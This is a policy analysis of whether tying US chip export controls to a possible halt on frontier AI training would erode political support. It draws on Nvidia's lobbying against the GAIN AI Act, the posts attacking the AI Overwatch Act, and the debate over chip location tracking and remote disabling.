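# Whether adding a halt purpose would erode support for chip export controls

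## What chip export controls and cloud identification rules do, and what a halt purpose would change

Chip export controls are US rules that require companies to get a government licence before they send advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to many foreign countries and buyers. The chips do the huge volume of arithmetic needed to train and run large AI models, and the American company Nvidia is their leading supplier. The United States introduced the controls in 2022 to limit China's access to computing power with military uses and to slow its AI development. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

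Some researchers who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe want governments to be able to stop or pause the training of the most capable AI systems, at home as well as abroad. They see the chip controls as part of how governments could do this. Adding this second aim, the halt purpose, might drive away companies, legislators and allied governments that now back or tolerate the controls for security reasons. It might also attract people who worry about AI safety but have never taken an interest in trade rules.

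### How a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress passed it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law that almost always passes and to which legislators attach other bills. The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS change its rules without first publishing a draft for comment. BIS invokes national security and foreign policy as its purposes under the Act. The preamble to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ties both to maintaining US technological superiority and to US leadership in AI.

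Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the chip, its destination and the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies processors by technical measures, chiefly total processing performance (TPP), a rating of computing speed. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any buyer worldwide with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences for such buyers.

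BIS then reviews the application with other agencies. Officials expect to refuse applications under a "presumption of denial" and weigh each sale on its facts under "case-by-case" review. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed letter", without publishing a general rule.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 extends the controls on chip shipments to cover how the chips are used. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or the other restricted countries. That threshold equals the combined rating of more than 570 of the strongest chips that BIS will consider licensing for sale to China. The same rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026),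 adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers. It also covers chips already abroad, so a foreign data centre needs authorisation to begin serving Chinese firms above the threshold.

Cloud customer identification rules, often called know-your-customer rules, require companies that rent out computing power to check and record who their customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to do this for their foreign customers. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects exporters to obtain records of the checks that foreign data centres carry out, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

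These rules apply to foreign places and foreign customers. BIS describes the 2018 Act as covering exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, which gives the government no evident basis for stopping an American company from training a model on its own chips at home. It is legally unsettled whether export controls cover even foreigners who rent chips located inside the United States, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), which reports from a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The House of Representatives has passed a Remote Access Security Act that would settle the question by extending export-control authority to cloud computing.

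### What China may buy in December 2026

The most powerful chips that can be sold to China are Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, such as AMD's MI325X. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny licences for these chips too. It now reviews applications case by case if the chips rate below 21,000 TPP and a set limit on memory bandwidth, and if the exporter certifies that it meets certain conditions. An exporter may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The exports must not delay American orders, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

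Stronger chips remain under the presumption of denial. Nvidia once pressed for permission to sell China its Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, but never got it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Actual trade is also below what the law allows. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of the H200 and related chips in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then told investors in November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Beijing has its own restrictions because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

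The purpose of the controls is less settled than their details. Tang and Tran see an unresolved choice between capping China's AI capability, slowing its growth, and merely shaping the conditions under which it develops. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a commercial aim. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the country to promoting American technology around the world for legitimate commercial use while denying it to those who would threaten national security. A halt purpose would therefore join several existing aims, most of which are based on the assumption that America should stay ahead.

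### What a halt would need from these tools

The most direct account is *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI. In the paper, he examines what would leave governments unable to halt that development later if they came to think it necessary, but he does not call for a halt now.

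The halt Barnett has in mind is a ban on training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. He targets training because it is the stage governments can see. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. There is also no known way to prove to a rival state that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. The ban therefore depends on knowing where large groups of chips are and what they are being used for.

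To enforce a halt, governments would have to know where the chips are. Smuggled chips are the obvious gap because they leave no formal record, so Barnett recommends stronger export-control enforcement, which would serve both the security purpose and the halt purpose. But most AI chips are in American data centres, where export rules don't apply. A government that enforced those rules perfectly would still not know where most chips are, so Barnett also wants AI developers to report their hardware stockpiles.

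The chips would also have to sit in a limited number of monitored data centres. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them remote access through cloud companies instead, so that the hardware stays in large, trackable sites. The two purposes can conflict here. The November 2026 rule makes it harder for Chinese firms to rent chips in third countries, and Tang and Tran warn that firms that lose cloud access may buy hardware instead, which could add to smuggling. Less remote access helps deny China computing power, but someone who wants to find every large cluster later may prefer a Chinese customer in a known data centre in Malaysia to the same customer with its own chips in an unknown building. The warning is the judgement of Tang and Tran's working group, and they don't measure how many firms would switch.

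Finally, chip production would have to remain concentrated. A handful of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and of the machines that print circuits. Barnett wants governments to preserve this concentration by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment, and he considers it much easier to track new chips at the factory than to find chips already sold. This requirement fits current policy most closely, but Tang and Tran argue that each new layer of monitoring gives China another reason to build its own supply chain, and a second supply chain outside American influence would be hard for a halt regime to monitor.

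Even with all of this in place, a halt would still require hardware that can tell training from ordinary use, restrictions on some AI research, and inspections that rival states trust. Barnett calls his recommendations "initial infrastructure" that would make restraint possible if governments ever judged it necessary, and he expects them to cost relatively little today. That estimate leaves out an important political risk, the loss of support for the export controls on which his plan relies. This risk is also missing from his list of five political risks to a halt, which includes lobbying by AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections.

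One of Barnett's proposals shows how such a loss might begin. He wants new chips to prove their location *in order to function*. Location verification checks where a chip is and does not by itself allow anyone to switch the chip off. A chip that stops working when the check fails is much closer to remote disabling, often called a kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner stop a chip. A legislator might accept the location check as a measure against smuggling but object to the shut-off.

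### Three ways of joining the two aims

Advocates of a halt can leave the controls as they are and plan to use them later for a halt. Barnett's advice to strengthen export enforcement is an example of this *unstated use*. BIS would go on citing national security, and no legislator would have to vote on a halt. The law would not state the aim, but Barnett published his reasons, and opponents of the controls can quote them.

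A government could instead write the halt purpose into the export or cloud rules themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this *added purpose*, a "Compute Pause Button". Joep Meindertsma, a co-author, belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. The paper lists export controls and customer checks for chip buyers among the instruments of a pause, along with limits built into the chips and the remote or automatic shutdown of clusters that exceed a threshold. Under such a scheme, BIS would license chips partly to keep anyone, including American companies, from training beyond the limit. BIS justified its January 2026 rule by the benefits of American leadership in AI, and it would have to defend that position alongside a limit on American companies.

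The remaining option is a *separate law*, a statute or treaty that contains the power to halt and may use data that the controls produce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, including Barnett, 2025) drafts such a treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that amount. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would use export controls as a means of enforcement.

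The treaty route keeps the halt purpose out of the export rules, but it changes the purpose of the controls more than either of the other routes. Today's licence system treats China as the country to keep out, whereas Scher and colleagues would make it a leading member of the treaty alongside the United States, with inspection rights. They state that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A senator who votes for chip controls to protect that lead would have a clear reason to oppose the treaty, and perhaps some reason to distrust controls whose other advocates want the treaty.

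These proposals come from a small group. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis all work at the same institute, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from earlier work there. The proposals give a good account of what a halt would require, but they are poor evidence of what chipmakers or governments would tolerate. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume it.

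### Whose support matters, and how it shows

Four groups can make the controls work or fail. Chipmakers apply for the licences and know their buyers. Cloud providers hold the customer records. Members of Congress write the statutes, and allied governments regulate companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, whose products BIS cannot fully police alone. The groups can be compared by how they vote, what they lobby for, which rules they adopt and how well they comply, though each of these measures can mislead.

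A vote for a large package doesn't show support for every part of it. In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the NDAA. The NDAA has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Members' statements and actions before the bills go into the package are better evidence of their support for the bills than the final vote.

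Senator Jim Banks of Indiana told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing that the company had spent five million dollars fighting Banks's 2025 bill, which would have given American customers priority in buying AI chips. The bill had nothing to do with halting AI, so Nvidia would presumably also resist a control with a halt purpose. Its opposition would therefore be weak evidence that the new purpose had reduced support. Opposition from a company or legislator who had previously accepted the controls would be stronger evidence.

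Allied governments show whether they support export controls by adopting matching rules or protesting. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports both events but does not claim that the protests caused the decision, and a new administration had taken office since the rule was issued.

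Compliance, meaning whether companies seek licences, keep records and turn away doubtful customers, is the hardest of the four to interpret. When Nvidia stopped its licensed sales to China in November 2026, Beijing was restricting imports, Washington had just tightened its rules, and the company's board had removed Huang days earlier. No one outside the company can tell which of these mattered, and none of them amounts to support for the controls.

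A direct test would put two versions of one rule, with and without the halt purpose, before the same legislators, companies and allied officials. No such test is known. Surveys of the general public are a poor substitute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites several as signs that limits on AI development could find public support in the United States and Britain, but they don't show whether people who favour limits want export licences used for that purpose, let alone how a chipmaker would respond. The remaining evidence comes from cases in which someone tied a chip or cloud rule to fears about AI, or in which the government stopped an AI system for security reasons, such as the June 2026 order that took two models of the AI company Anthropic offline. The most useful cases are those where a group that had accepted a control changed its position, because the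 group's commercial objection was already known.

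## Nvidia's campaign to tie chip controls to fear of AI

Nvidia's commercial interests make its opposition weak evidence about a halt purpose, but its lobbying tested whether legislators who backed chip controls to stay ahead of China would mind a link to fear of AI. In 2025 the company began saying publicly that such fear had shaped American chip rules. Two bills came before legislators in the following months. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, but congressional leaders dropped it two months later. The AI Overwatch Act then cleared a House committee within a week of a burst of hostile social-media posts.

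### What Nvidia stood to lose

In spring 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to comply with earlier limits. Jander (2025), in *NVIDIA Faces Tough Challenge on China*, reported management's complaint that the United States was missing a $50 billion market opportunity. That is Nvidia's own estimate, and its recent sales to China have been far smaller, but it gives an idea of how large the company thought the opportunity was when the fight in Congress began.

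Nvidia's spending in Washington grew with the controls. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, the company spent $90,000 on federal lobbying in 2022 and nearly $5 million in 2025, and increased its lobbyists from four to 34. By August 2026, it had spent more than $2.5 million that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade group, whose board includes Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spent a record $1.8 million in 2025.

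A former official of the association told CBS that Nvidia would not let the group write even "we recognize your national security concerns" in its statements. This is one anonymous person's account, and an Nvidia spokesperson said that Teter engages in "respectful back-and-forth". If the account is right, Nvidia rejected the security case for the controls and would have fought them even if it had no safety motive to point to.

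### What the GAIN AI Act required

On 2 September 2025 the Senate published a draft of the annual defence bill, the NDAA, that contained a proposal by Banks, a Republican. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) lists what a chipmaker would have had to certify to get an export licence. American customers had to have the first chance to buy the chips, and none could still be waiting for an order. The sale could not reduce American supply or give the foreign buyer better terms, and the buyer could not use the chips to undercut American companies outside its own home market. The government would have had to refuse the licence unless the exporter certified all of these points.

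The requirement began at 2,400 TPP, BIS's measure of computing speed, and a separate limit on memory bandwidth also covered the H20. The draft, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*, made it US policy to refuse export licenses for chips rated at 4,800 or above. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 16,000.

Early readers disagreed about which buyers this would affect. Tom's Hardware took the draft to cover sales to allies, while Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) described the certifications as applying to "countries of concern", meaning countries under a US arms embargo and countries that host, or plan to host, their military or intelligence facilities. Banks revised the text in October. By then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025),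 it gave American companies priority over buyers in arms-embargoed countries such as China, Russia and Iran.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsored the GAIN AI Act, said in the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* that American customers should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants". That purpose had nothing to do with dangerous AI, and some critics attacked it without mentioning anyone's views on AI risk. In *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell argued that the bill was protectionist because it would ration even older chips that posed no security threat. Reason, a libertarian magazine, made much the same objection.

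People who worry about catastrophic AI also supported the bill, and they argued for it in the sponsors' terms. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* quotes Brian McGrail, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, calling the bill "America First, for AI". The Center for AI Safety had organised the 2023 public letter warning that AI could cause human extinction. So Nvidia had some basis for suspecting that safety advocates supported the bill, but no comparable basis for saying that they had written their fears into it.

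### How the word "doomer" reached the bill

Nvidia accused the government of a hidden motive before the company began using "doomer," a dismissive label for people who think advanced AI could destroy humanity. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the next administration abandoned. Nvidia said the rule was "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure" and would do nothing for American security, Fortune (2025) reported. That spring, Nvidia argued in public with Anthropic, an AI developer that supports export controls. Anthropic responded by telling Fortune that "National security is bigger than the interest of any single company."

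On 4 September, two days after the Senate published its draft, an Nvidia spokesperson sent Tom's Hardware a comment on the GAIN AI Act. The spokesperson called the Diffusion Rule "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction" and said Congress should not revive it. The spokesperson also accused "pundits feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply" of trying to overturn President Trump's plan for AI.

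Nvidia's comment applied the "doomer" label to the old AI Diffusion Rule. In a second statement the same week, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the bill was "just another variation of the AI Diffusion Rule", though perhaps with "good intentions". Anyone who read both statements could conclude that doomers were behind the bill, although Nvidia had not quite said so. Tom's Hardware made that connection in its headline, which put "Doomer science fiction" directly above news of the bill.

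By blaming unnamed pundits, Nvidia also avoided accusing the senators. Banks and his colleagues could decide that someone had misled them, which is easier for a Republican to accept from a company close to the White House than a charge of bad faith. Nvidia's comparison with the Diffusion Rule presented the bill as the return of a Biden policy. Howell made the same comparison at length without using the word "doomer."

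### The reporting that made the label plausible

Politico had already given Washington reason to believe that people with such fears were organising there. Its 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* traced funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that promotes evidence-based giving and includes many people worried about human extinction.

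This money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to pay the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were helping the majority leader with AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow on staff. Open Philanthropy had also granted $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and, in 2023 alone, more than $15 million to RAND. Jason Matheny, who was by then running RAND, had been the Georgetown centre's founding director and had then overseen technology and national security policy in the White House under Biden, whose administration introduced the chip controls.

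Moskovitz had also been an early investor in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on the company's board. Another official, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of her brother Dario, the chief executive. A critic could therefore use published facts to link Anthropic, which supported chip controls, to the people Nvidia called doomers.

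Politico was writing about a different kind of licence, though, a government permit to develop advanced AI models. Critics of the permit mostly wanted more regulation of AI, and soon. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic concerns "speculative science fiction" because he thought they distracted Congress from harms already happening. Two years later, Nvidia used nearly the same phrase to argue for fewer rules. Its statements did not cite the reporting, and the resemblance may be a coincidence.

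The organisations denied running a campaign. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson said that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. But it looked bad that Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had circulated a plan for licensing AI developers and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Alstott said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff, and RAND said he had asked them to keep it offline because it was not final.

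### Passage in the Senate and removal in December

The label did not visibly drive away the bill's sponsors. Five days after Nvidia's "doomer" comment, Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) reported that the measure was gaining backers. On 9 October the Senate passed its version of the defence bill, which included the measure. Two weeks later Banks said he and his colleagues had made it "stronger in a lot of ways". His co-sponsors included the Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick as well as Warren and two other Democrats.

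Banks, in turn, said of Nvidia, "Their opposition makes me very suspicious," in an interview for the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Sen. Banks 'Very Suspicious' Of Nvidia Opposition To Bill Restricting Chip Sales*, and called putting American buyers first "common sense". He was answering Nvidia's opposition in general and did not address the charge about doomers. He may have thought the charge too weak to deserve a reply, or nobody he needed to persuade may have raised it.

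The White House was a more serious obstacle. In September David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). He made a commercial argument, warning that China was quickly learning to do without American chips and that the United States would lose the race to Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, unless American companies could sell more widely. In November the White House asked Congress to reject the bill, according to investingLive's *White House wants Congress to oppose export-restrictions targeting Nvidia chips to China* (2025), which cited Bloomberg.

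The House had no matching provision, so the measure could survive only if leaders of both chambers kept it in the compromise text. Punchbowl News' *Chip industry fights 'America First' export control proposal* reported that the chipmakers' association was pressing those leaders to remove it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, came to Washington on 3 December and spoke to reporters outside the House Speaker's office. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reported that he also met Trump, argued against the bill and held a closed-door meeting with Senate Republicans. Lawmakers left the measure out that week. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, which carries Bloomberg's account, described a contest between Nvidia and an alliance of China hawks and AI safety advocates. Microsoft and Amazon had also backed the bill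 because it would have given them priority over Chinese rivals in buying chips.

Banks later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million against the bill. CBS reports about that much for all of the company's federal lobbying in 2025, so the amount spent on this bill must be smaller. Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying disclosures, counts $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, when the fight began, and a lower total for the year than CBS does. In the autumn of 2025, Banks had said only that Nvidia was spending "literally millions".

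Much of what Banks wanted became policy anyway. The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China put American orders first and capped shipments. Banks said in March that the department had "incorporated much of GAIN AI" into the rule, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Speaks at Hill and Valley Forum on AI Race* (2026). If the administration had objected to the bill as doomer policy, it probably would not have borrowed from it a few weeks later. It may instead have objected because it wanted to sell chips to China and set the terms itself.

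### The January 2026 posts against the AI Overwatch Act

Representative Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. The bill would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. Trump formally approved H200 sales to China on 14 January 2026. The next day about a dozen right-wing accounts on X, several with more than a million followers, began attacking Mast's bill.

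Most of the evidence that someone coordinated the posts comes from Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, a newsletter article from the Midas Project, a group that scrutinises AI companies. The article found the same wording in many of the posts. Seven said that the bill would "strip" Trump of power or authority, and two blamed "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two accounts typed a lower-case L in place of the capital I in "AI", an error that is hard to make without copying. Several of the accounts had links to earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a public-relations firm that has paid conservative influencers for posts.

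Model Republic found no record of payment for these posts and did not establish that Influenceable was involved. It allows that like-minded people may simply have passed around talking points. Laura Loomer, the best known of the posters, has strongly denied taking money. No evidence ties Nvidia to the posts, though it was an obvious beneficiary and Huang had publicly opposed the bill. Nvidia did not respond to Model Republic's request for comment.

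The posts made little use of the doomer label. They mostly accused Democrats of trying to take control of chip exports away from Trump, even though the bill's sponsor and co-sponsors were all Republicans. Of the posts that Model Republic quotes, only Loomer's named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. She listed him among the bill's supporters as a "Democrat AI executive", alongside "Never-Trumpers" and former Biden staff, and called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight". Her post repeated the accusation that supporters had a hidden motive, but the motive was now party loyalty instead of fear of AI. Sacks reposted another of the attacks with the comment "Correct", though he may have been agreeing only with its point about presidential authority.

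On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill with bipartisan support, and the text would also have banned sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee met with Amodei in February despite the attack on him, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) quotes two senators who spoke about him afterwards without hostility. Rounds said that Amodei and Huang disagreed about selling chips to China but shared the goal of American leadership in AI. Banks introduced a Senate version of the bill that spring, with Cotton among the co-sponsors.

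### Whether the label or the White House did the damage

The public record suggests that the doomer label was probably not what defeated the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia used the label in September and the bill was gone by December, but its sponsors kept backing it, and the measure got through the Senate a month after Nvidia's statement. It failed at the point where a few leaders could remove it quietly and the White House was asking them to. Sacks's recorded reasons concerned market share. The label may still have had some effect, because much of the persuasion happened in private, where a remark about who was really behind the bill could have moved a wavering House leader without leaving a trace.

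This evidence is limited because senators voted on the measure only as part of the whole defence bill. In January, Sacks's public support for the attacks did not stop Mast's committee, which suggests that White House opposition does not always settle the matter. But Mast both wrote the bill and chaired the committee, and its members voted days after Trump had approved the sales that worried them. White House opposition seems to have mattered most where leaders were negotiating in private.

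If the label did reduce support for the controls after all, writing a halt purpose into the export rules would reduce it from the first day, because opponents could quote the text instead of hinting at the motives behind it. Banks could call his bill common sense because it said nothing about stopping AI. A sponsor of a rule with an added halt purpose would have to defend stopping AI development to colleagues who joined to win a race. An unstated purpose would avoid this unless someone discovered it. Then the sponsors could face the same hostility over controls they had already voted for, and some would feel used.

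If the White House made the difference, the president's view of a halt matters more than the label. An administration that wants American chips to dominate world markets would resist an openly stated halt purpose with or without Nvidia's vocabulary. An administration that had come to fear advanced AI might get that purpose through Congress. Exposing an unstated halt purpose would do little harm while the president supported the controls, since members of Congress could keep citing China. It would matter if a president wanted to loosen the controls and needed a more acceptable reason than increasing chip sales.

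The second explanation is more likely for the bill that died in 2025, but it is only slightly reassuring for anyone planning to add a halt purpose. Nvidia's accusation did not sway the sponsors when nothing in their bill supported it. Nobody in these episodes had to defend a chip control that included the power to halt AI training.

No one uncovered a plan to use the controls for a halt. The closest thing to such a discovery was the 2023 reporting on AI fellows in Congress. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that it was a conflict of interest for congressional fellows to work on issues in which their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, said, "There should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." Advocates who say in print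 that they hope to use the controls for a later halt, as Barnett has, at least leave opponents less to expose.

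## Chip tracking and the objection that it could become a remote off-switch

Nvidia's talk of doomers was about motives, which are hard to prove either way. Opponents of chip controls can also raise a technical worry, that a chip that reports its location to the United States might one day be shut off on American orders. One of the three bills that leaders added to the defence package in December 2026 covers chip tracking, and days earlier Nvidia had said it would require some foreign customers to run tracking software. Both measures are aimed at smuggling, but anyone planning to halt AI training would also find the tracking useful, and might want an off-switch too.

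### How a chip can show where it is

A trusted server can verify a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. The server sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that no other chip holds, so another machine can't answer in its place. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because a signal in optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer a server in Singapore in roughly three milliseconds at best, while a chip in Shenzhen would need about 26. A busy network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look nearer unless someone has extracted its key.

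Recent chips can already sign statements about their own condition, a feature called attestation, so the CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that location checks need only a software update. Nvidia built something similar in 2025. According to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with the company's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can. That is probably accurate enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to identify a building.

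A chip that fails a location check can keep computing. Remote disabling requires a chip that either obeys an outside stop command or needs regular permission to run and shuts down when the permission lapses. Barnett's proposal that chips prove their location to function is a version of the second design.

A stop command reaches only connected chips, so a smuggler could avoid it by keeping the chips offline. Requiring permission that expires unless renewed would stop those chips too. But a fault in the permission service, or a dispute with the government behind it, would also stop the chips of customers who had done nothing wrong.

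### What the Chip Security Act would require

Chip tracking came to Congress as a remedy for smuggling. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported on 5 May that a lawmaker planned to require checks on the location of AI chips after sale. Later that month Senator Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025). It would require exporters to tell the government if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. The Senate text would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips.

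The first version also allowed for more than tracking. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a second phase in which the Commerce and Defense departments would assess further mechanisms and could require them within two years. The paper's examples are protection against tampering and "functionality throttling", which means limiting what a chip can do. Throttling is close to remote disabling, though the departments would have had to study it, not require it.

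Later versions had weaker requirements. An amendment that Huizenga drafted in August for the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) allowed a year instead of 180 days. It presented tracking as a way to sell more chips, on the reasoning that if the government could detect smuggling, it could relax its controls and allow larger shipments to partner countries.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's site. Location signals are one of several options from which the Commerce Department would choose. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip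 Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the version that leaders cleared for the defence package in December as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Eastland reported that the bill had changed little in the final negotiations.

The law might therefore never require a chip to report its position. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, points out that periodic inspections are weak because an operator who knows roughly when the auditors will come can move chips off-site beforehand. Nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for the same reason. Senator Warren said she wanted every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", and an occasional inventory would only partly do that.

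### The objections from industry and from Beijing

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026. Its president, John Neuffer, said in DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act* that the group could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He called the features complex and costly and warned that rushing them into law could undermine global trust in American chips. The association also joined the CCIA, a trade group for computer and communications companies, and several other groups in asking the committee to have government and industry engineers evaluate the technology first.

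Nvidia's engineers seem to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, cost and customer trust were more serious objections than technical feasibility.

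The trust objection has two parts. The first is about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that a mandatory location feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Software experts whom Reuters consulted thought Nvidia could avoid that, and the CAIS Action Fund argues the same. The second part is about what foreign customers will believe, which better engineering can't settle.

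An early example came from China in 2025, when its top cybersecurity regulator called Nvidia in to ask whether its chips, including the H20, contained back doors, meaning hidden ways past their security. Reuters linked the questioning to American calls for location verification. The regulator had its own reasons to discourage purchases from Nvidia, so its alarm may have been partly tactical. Even so, the tracking proposals were enough to raise the suspicion without anyone in Congress having to mention halting AI.

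In December 2025, Nvidia wrote in *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* that its processors "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". It also told Reuters that neither it nor any remote party could disable one of its processors. These statements describe the chips Nvidia was selling at the time, and don't commit the company to refusing a switch if Congress required one.

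### What Nvidia's tracking software does

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia said the software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. The same kind of software had been optional a year earlier.

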